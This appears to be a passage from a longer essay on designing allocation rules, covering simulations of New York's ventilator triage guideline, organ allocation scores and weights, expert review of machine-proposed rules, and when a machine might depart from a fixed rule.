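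### 20,000 simulated runs

Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline*, tested New York's rule on patients from a different hospital system. They assumed the shortage began when patients were using 250 ventilators, or 95% of the pre-pandemic supply. The resulting crisis lasted 15 days and involved 674 patients. New York's procedure breaks ties by lot, so they ran it and an improved version 10,000 times each. They also had to fill three gaps in the guidelines, such as which category to assign to patients who scored exactly 7 on the first day.

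In an average run, 164 patients lost their ventilator or never received one. All of them had received one in reality, and 44.4% had survived. Of the patients who received the reallocated ventilators, 34.8% had survived. The difference is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), but a rule meant to save the most lives should have given the ventilators to patients with a clearly higher survival rate.

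Most of the harm came from the later checks. About 154 of the 164 patients had a ventilator and lost it. New York's rule puts all such patients in the lowest category and chooses among them by lottery, although their prospects differ widely. Nearly half of the patients who did not get or keep a ventilator had been on one for at least a week and had either a middling score or a low score that had stopped improving. In reality, 60.6% of this group survived.

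However, these patients were recovering slowly, and a ventilator taken from one of them might have served two others in turn. Comparing survival rates leaves this out, so it may make the rule look worse than it was.

The two studies differ on where New York's rule fails. Grand-Clément and colleagues found that it performed worst when patients arrived. Walsh and colleagues found that it refused only about ten patients on arrival, of whom 23% had survived, and that it did worse at the later checks. The findings may differ partly because the studies handled patients with a score of 0 differently. In both studies, the rule did little to achieve its main goal.

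Walsh and colleagues' improved version divides the lowest category by current score and takes ventilators from the sickest patients first. Of the patients who lost out, 25.3% had survived in reality, down from 44.4% under the original rule. The number who lost out rose from 164 to 188, because the original rule had left some ventilators with patients who soon died, whose deaths freed the ventilators anyway. About 47 people who could have survived lost out, instead of 73. Clinicians, rather than a search program, made this improvement by seeing where the old rule failed and changing one part of it, although they too tested the change on the patients who had revealed the problem.

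Missing measurements also affected the results, because the program counted an organ system as healthy when its part of the SOFA score was missing. Of the patients given the highest priority on arrival, 30.7% lacked at least three of the six parts, and only 20% of these survived, about the same as in the lowest priority category. Any rule that uses the score, whether found by search or written by experts, will give very sick patients too much priority if these measurements are missing.

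### Results by race and ethnicity

Some critics feared that rules based on the SOFA score would further disadvantage minorities. Walsh and colleagues compared the groups under New York's original rule.

| Group | Share of all crisis patients | Share of those who lost out | Share of those who received a reallocated ventilator |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 12.2% | 11.6% | 12.2% |
| Asian | 9.9% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
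| White | 45.1% | 48.0% | 41.0% |
| Race unknown | 32.2% | 30.4% | 34.1% |
| Hispanic | 25.7% | 22.3% | 25.9% |

They conclude that neither the original rule nor the improved one appeared to worsen disparities. White patients made up a slightly larger share of those who lost ventilators than of the cohort, perhaps because they tended to go on ventilators earlier in the wave and so faced more of the later checks.

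This is only weak reassurance. The records omit race for nearly a third of the patients, and only about 19 African American patients lost ventilators in an average run, so the study could easily have missed a moderate disparity. Even if a group lost ventilators in proportion to its numbers, it could still lose more people who would have survived if the score made the group look sicker than it was. To detect this, researchers would have to compare the survival of patients from different groups who had the same score.

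### Lives saved, and what the count leaves out

Simulations like these can show which rule leads to fewer deaths, given their assumptions, but cannot show that the number of deaths is the right measure. Suppose one rule saves ten people who will each live another five years, and a second rule saves eight people who will each live another 40. The first rule saves more lives, but the second saves more years of life, 320 compared with 50. Grand-Clément and colleagues suggest years of life as an objective for future work. A search with that objective would probably favour younger patients, which the Task Force allowed only to break ties.

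A simulation can still change a moral argument by supplying a fact. Taking a ventilator from a patient violates the duty to care for that patient, and the usual justification is that it saves others. Grand-Clément and colleagues found that New York's rule saved only two or three more lives than first come, first served. They argue that if guidelines save so few extra lives, removing ventilators may have no ethical justification.

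The simulated staff also always obey. On the worst day in Walsh and colleagues' simulation, real staff would have had to withhold or withdraw ventilators from 29 people. Ethicists generally regard removing a ventilator as morally equivalent to refusing one, but Grand-Clément and colleagues note that removal may distress clinicians more. New York's guidelines are voluntary, and in 2015 the Task Force warned that state law did not protect staff from being sued for following them. Walsh and colleagues mention only one actual case of ventilator rationing in the city during the spring of 2020, so there is almost no evidence of how staff would behave. Disobedience might sometimes save lives, for example if a nurse refused to turn away a patient with a score of 0.

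### Where the question stands in 2026

Learned medical rules have improved since these studies. Xu and colleagues, for example, fitted their rules to labelled answers and matched leading prediction methods, but this doesn't show that the rules would beat one that clinicians wrote for a shortage.

The newest work on ventilators, *Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), uses a simulator to compare eight written policies, running each 10,000 times on the records of 2,365 patients. The policies are New York's rule, its improved version, four sets of rules from Saskatchewan, Maryland, Pennsylvania and California, a lottery, and first come, first served. They differ in their values as well as their thresholds. For example, California's rules exempt critical care workers from triage for three days, and Pennsylvania's give some priority to patients from disadvantaged areas.

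None of the eight policies came from a search, and the survival results will appear in a separate publication. It is therefore still unknown whether a searched triage rule would beat the best rules that clinicians can write after seeing the data. Grand-Clément and colleagues' tree saved about nine more lives than New York's original rule, but they did not test it against the improved version. The code for the eight policies is public, so other researchers could add a searched tree and test all nine on patients whose records were not used to design any of them.

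## Combining search with human judgment

Designers can divide the work between people and software, because people must supply the aims of a search and the rules that people write need testing. People can set the aims and let a search find the rule, write the rule and use a simulator to test and repair it, or review readable rules that a search proposes.

### People set the aims and a search finds the rule

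Some patients who need a kidney have a willing donor whose kidney their body would reject. A kidney exchange swaps donors between such pairs. In 2015, John Dickerson and Tuomas Sandholm presented FutureMatch, a system in which experts choose an aim, such as making transplanted kidneys last as long as possible, and a program learns how to pursue it. An exchange that makes as many swaps as it can today may use up a donor who would have enabled more swaps next month. FutureMatch therefore gives each type of patient and donor a number that estimates its value in later swaps, and tunes these numbers in simulation. On data from a US exchange, it achieved the chosen aim better than matching that ignored the future. Even when the aim favoured patients who are hard to match, it produced more transplants than ordinary matching that aimed only to maximise transplants.

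In 2022, Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind let voters set the goal of a search, an approach they called "democratic AI". Players with unequal funds chose how much to put into a shared pot, which grew and was then divided among them. The researchers trained simulated players to act and vote like real ones, then searched for the way of dividing the pot that won the most votes. Real players preferred the result to several standard schemes, including equal shares. It rewarded people for contributing a large part of what they had, even if that was little, and gave almost nothing to those who held back. With this method, nobody has to state how much weight each value should get. However, a scheme can also win a majority by treating a minority badly.

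The United States has tried a similar division of labour on a national scale, for organs from deceased donors. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the rules, and a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees the network. The older rules sort patients into classes with hard boundaries. OPTN's *Update on Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata* (2022) describes the replacement, a single score that combines all the relevant features of donor and patient. Lungs switched to such a score in March 2023.

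To build a score, a committee first chooses attributes, such as urgency and distance, and a scale for rating patients on each one, and then decides how much weight each attribute gets. For the weights, OPTN asked patients, clinicians and others in the transplant community to compare attributes two at a time, a technique called the analytic hierarchy process. Suppose a nurse says that urgency matters twice as much as survival after the transplant, which matters twice as much as distance. If she also says that urgency matters four times as much as distance, her answers are consistent and give weights of 57%, 29% and 14%. If she instead says "twice" for that last comparison, the standard calculation gives 49%, 31% and 20%, so one inconsistent answer raises the weight of distance by more than a third.

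The next step is simulation. Weaver, Miller and colleagues (2022) compared four sets of kidney weights with the current policy. The committee made its request in May and received the report in October. According to OPTN's *Second Round of Simulated Modeling Results for Continuous Distribution*, the first round tested extreme policies and the second helped to refine them. When a round takes about five months, a committee can check a few proposals but cannot search through many.

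In *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025) removed this obstacle by cutting the time needed to simulate a year of kidney allocation from more than six hours to about 15 seconds. Simulating 1,000 policies one after another would take about four hours instead of more than eight months. They simulated thousands of policies and used multi-objective optimisation to find those that could not be improved on one outcome without doing worse on another. Committee members could explore the results and run the optimisation themselves on a website.

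The faster simulator also let people state the outcome they wanted, such as shorter waits for children, instead of setting the weights in a patient's score themselves. A program could then search for the weights that produced that outcome. Nobody can tell from experience whether shortening children's waits takes a weight of 10 points or 20, because that depends on who else is on the list.

### What the weights hide

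The search has not yet changed how anyone receives a kidney. HRSA's *Modernization in Action* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the agency paused all new work on composite scores until OPTN had dealt with "allocation out of sequence", which means offering an organ to someone who is not next on the list. HRSA later linked a rise in this practice to the lung score, but only as a correlation. OPTN's board changed the lung weights by emergency action in November 2025, and the new weights took effect in May 2026.

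| Attribute | Weight before | Weight now |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying within a year without a transplant | 25% | 23.61% |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25% | 23.61% |
| Biology that makes a match hard to find | 15% | 14.17% |
| Age under 18 | 20% | 18.89% |
| Having donated an organ | 5% | 4.72% |
| Closeness to the donor hospital | 10% | 15% |

The change was larger than the table shows, because the board also replaced the scales that turn distance into points. Under the formulas in OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025), a patient 1,000 nautical miles from the donor used to score 1.25 points less than one 400 miles away. The gap is now 9 points. Changing the weight alone would have made it 1.9.

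The effect on patients depends on yet another scale. For patients aged 12 and over, the points for urgency are

W × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24,

where W is the weight and d is the number of days in the next year that the patient would live, on average, without a transplant. Suppose the patient 400 miles away would survive the whole year, and the patient 1,000 miles away differs only in distance and urgency. Under the old score, the distant patient came first if d was below about 275 days. Now d has to be below about 102. People who had to say only whether closeness deserves 10% or 15% could not have known that they were deciding this.

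The dispute over the change was partly about who sets the aims. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, objects that the board acted against the unanimous advice of the medical experts on OPTN's lung committee and without the usual prior public comment. The board wanted shorter journeys and fewer hospitals near the top of each list, so that the organisations placing lungs would have less reason to skip patients. Some evidence favoured the old weights. In research publicised by the American Thoracic Society (2025), patients had a lower risk of dying or leaving the waiting list after the 2023 score was introduced, and the sickest benefited most. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed. HRSA (2026) invited comments until 3 July, and the emergency change lapses after twelve months unless the board adopts it.

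Agreeing on aims does not help if the simulator leaves out something the rule affects. OPTN's board told its committees to consider whether a new score would lead to more unused organs. A later kidney report by the federal transplant registry, SRTR, describes one version of its simulator that predicts organ use without any information about the patients on the list. Another version does not model use at all, so neither could show that a ranking makes hospitals turn down more kidneys.

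People can also set limits on what a search may do. *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (Okada, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which regions merge their waiting lists. Merging wastes fewer organs, so every region could gain. But a policy that treats all patients equally often takes so many organs from regions with a high supply that they would do better on their own. Okada therefore searches for the most efficient policy that leaves each region at least about as well off as before. The search cannot settle the moral question of whether regions deserve this protection.

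### People write the rule and a simulator tests it

German hospitals belong to Eurotransplant, which allocates organs across several countries. Its written rules include a separate programme that matches kidneys from older donors with older recipients. *A discrete time simulation model for kidney allocation in Germany* tests this rule. The researchers modelled the current allocation process in software, using records of 19,517 transplants, and simulated the years from 2006 to 2017. The size of the waiting list, the ages of recipients and the predicted long-term survival were all very similar to the real figures. The researchers then removed the programme for older patients and ran the simulation again.

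In the simulation without the programme, younger adults faced less of a disadvantage in waiting time and transplants lasted slightly longer overall, but older patients had worse access to a kidney. The simulation replaced guesses about these effects with estimates, but people still have to decide whether the gains justify the loss.

When people have agreed on a utility function, a program can also repair a proposed rule. Suppose a porter proposes "stop for aids", which scores −10.10 in the corridor example. The program can try changing how the robot treats each kind of person, one kind at a time. Also stopping for people walking unaided lowers the score to −11.00, and no longer stopping for aids lowers it to −14.95. Also stopping for people on the floor raises it to −0.10. The porter gets back the original rule with one addition and can see which case made it necessary. Clinicians repaired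 New York's ventilator guideline by hand in much the same way.

This removes many of the gaps and misstatements that make stated rules unreliable, but the program can miss a better rule that differs in two places if neither change helps by itself. The simulator also has to include people on the floor, as the porter warned. If the designers ask him only for a rule, they will test it in a simulated corridor where nobody falls.

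### A search proposes rules and people review them

Geoffrey Webb built a system for this in the 1990s, called the Knowledge Factory. Earlier systems needed a specialist in knowledge engineering to mediate between the expert and the learning program. Webb, in *Integrating machine learning with knowledge acquisition through direct interaction with domain experts*, describes how a doctor or financial analyst can work with the program directly:

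1. The expert lists the features that matter and enters example cases with the right answers.
2. The program proposes if-then rules that fit the cases.
3. For each rule, the screen shows the cases it gets right, the cases to which it wrongly applies and the cases it misses.
4. The expert marks each rule as good, revisable or bad, and can edit it or add a counterexample.
5. The program learns again. It leaves good rules alone, deletes bad ones and changes the others as little as it can.

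Only the expert can mark a rule as good. At any stage, the expert can also add a feature that a learning program could not build by combining those it already has. This would help if a corridor robot's designers had forgotten that people sometimes pray on the floor.

Review is most useful when several rules fit the same cases equally well. This happens often, and the program's choice among them is then arbitrary. In one of Webb's examples, a single rule had 32,768 alternatives. The expert can ask for a short list, from the narrowest rule to the broadest, and choose using knowledge that is not in the data. A porter who saw "stop for anyone on the floor near the lift" next to "stop for anyone on the floor" would know at once that the lift appeared in the cases by coincidence.

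Webb's evidence shows that people can use the system, but not that it leads to better rules. Sixteen computer science students each built a diagnostic program for an artificial medical problem, using written background knowledge and 250 cases. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the system 4.4 for ease of use, but only 3.6 for how easy it was to judge the quality of a rule. Webb does not report how accurate their programs were, and says that the system still needs to be compared with other methods.

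Reviewers can inspect something similar in a recent proposal for heart transplants. HealthDay's *U.S. Candidate Risk Score Prioritizes Sicker Heart Transplant Candidates* (2026) describes a score that Grace Lyden and colleagues developed from the records of about 38,000 patients. It uses five laboratory measurements and four kinds of treatment device. Given one patient who dies without a transplant and one who doesn't, the score ranks the first higher about 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the current system of six urgency levels. The patient at the top of the list would have a 15.7% risk of dying within six weeks without a transplant, up from 11.2%.

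Because the score has only nine inputs, a cardiologist can check whether each one makes sense. A reviewer can also point out that the score measures urgency but leaves out how much a patient would gain from a new heart, and the most urgent patients do not necessarily gain the most. An analysis of who would be first in line does not measure lives saved, though one of the researchers says the new policy could save more.

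Reviewers can catch coincidences and missing features, but they may also accept a bad rule because it reads well. Many would probably approve "stop for aids", for example, despite its poor score. In the Knowledge Factory, a rule that the expert has marked as good stays in place even if later cases contradict it, unless the expert notices the counterexamples on the screen.

Reviewers may also reject a good rule because it is unfamiliar. Webb notes that some intended users may refuse to accept a correct solution. But a reviewer's surprise is still worth investigating. The strategies from Axelrod's search that defected first did well against eight fixed opponents, but the best strategies from later searches with many more opponents never defected first. A reviewer who had objected to defecting first would have been right to ask for a test against more opponents.

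Designers can reduce both errors by showing reviewers what a rule does before they read it. A program can find the cases where the proposed rule and the porters' current rule lead to different actions, and ask porters which action is better without saying which rule each came from. The porters would then judge the effects on people, such as someone being left on the floor, instead of the rule's wording.

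### When a machine should depart from its rule

*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) uses a rule against vehicles in a park to show how rules fail in situations that nobody foresaw. The rule protects people on foot, but it also keeps out an ambulance when somebody is lying injured in the park. Szabo and Modgil hold that the driver should realise the rule is mistaken in this case and break it. If a machine is driving, its designers have to decide whether it may do the same, and how.

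One option is to calculate. On the two-level theory that Hare inspired, an agent calculates when no rule applies or when the existing rules fall short. A machine can quickly check whether a rule applies. But a rule against vehicles plainly applies to an ambulance, and to discover that the rule falls short, the machine has to work out what will happen if it obeys, which is the work the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

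Calculating in a hurry also leads to errors. Szabo and Modgil imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin. With little time and computing power, it predicts that the blockade will last, so it saves the insulin for the many diabetics who will need it. A fuller analysis would have shown that the blockade was likely to end soon. If the robot had followed the rule "go to the room where someone is in immediate danger", it would have saved the patient without needing a forecast.

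Szabo and Modgil conclude that a machine should trust calculation less when its resources are limited, and trust rules less when the situation is new. Both conditions hold in the ambulance case, so the first part of their advice favors rules and the second favors calculation.

Calculation does better when the possible outcomes are few and their probabilities known. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) models the case of Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits two hours for his next delivery, he has an 84% chance of dying. If he steals, each of them has a 25% chance of dying, so the expected number of deaths falls from 0.84 to 0.5. Counting only deaths, theft remains the better choice unless Carla's risk exceeds 59%, so a rough estimate of her risk is enough. But such calculations make a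 machine's behaviour less predictable. If Carla knew that a machine would take her insulin whenever doing so reduced expected deaths, she might lock it away, and then the machine could not use it to help Hal.

Allowing exceptions can also do harm through false alarms, in which the machine breaks a rule it should have obeyed. Suppose a rule is wrong in one case in 1,000, and a machine recognises 90% of those cases but also wrongly detects an exception in 1% of ordinary ones. In 100,000 cases, it will break the rule rightly 90 times and wrongly 999 times. Allowing exceptions then does more good than harm only if obeying the rule when it is wrong is over 11 times as harmful as breaking it when it is right. That may be true for an ambulance carrying a dying patient, but not for a delivery van running late.

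Another option is to ask a person. This takes time, which an ambulance may not have, and people can make more and more exceptions. The organisations that place donated organs in the United States are supposed to follow a ranked list of patients. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*, they skipped patients for 19% of transplants from deceased donors in 2024, six times as often as a few years earlier. Their association, AOPO, defends many of these departures as rescues of organs that might otherwise have gone unused. It points out that 8,570 recovered kidneys went unused in 2023 after being offered more than 3,000 times each on average, and that hospitals had declined each rescued kidney more than 200 times on average.

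Yu (2026), in *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?*, gives a less favourable figure. The median position on the list at which organisations left the official order fell from 393 to 28. Both figures can be true, because a few kidneys with thousands of refusals would raise the average. But a median of 28 suggests that many departures came before anyone knew the kidney would be hard to place. The exception began as a way to save organs, but it made the list a poor guide to who would receive one.

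People can also consider exceptions in advance. A hospital that thinks the lung score underrates a patient can ask a review board for extra points. If the board approves them, they count whenever a lung becomes available, so the review doesn't delay the decision. OPTN can count how many requests the board grants.

The last option is to allow no exceptions. This is the fastest and most predictable policy, but it leaves the injured person in the park without an ambulance. It also needs a threshold for when the machine is uncertain. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* that forbidding every act that might break a rule would be too restrictive, so philosophers often suggest forbidding an act only when the chance of breaking a rule exceeds some limit. But if the limit rises with the expected benefit, the rule starts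 to turn back into a utilitarian calculation.

Designers can avoid most of the dilemma by writing foreseeable exceptions into the rule, such as "no vehicles, except ambulances answering a call". The machine then checks for a signal from the dispatcher, which is as quick as checking the original rule, and people in the park can learn what to expect. The machine still needs a default for cases nobody foresaw. A hospital robot can usually stop and call a nurse, since a late delivery rarely does serious harm. If an ambulance stops at the gate, the patient may die, so its designers have more reason to let a dispatcher override the rule immediately and review the decision afterwards.
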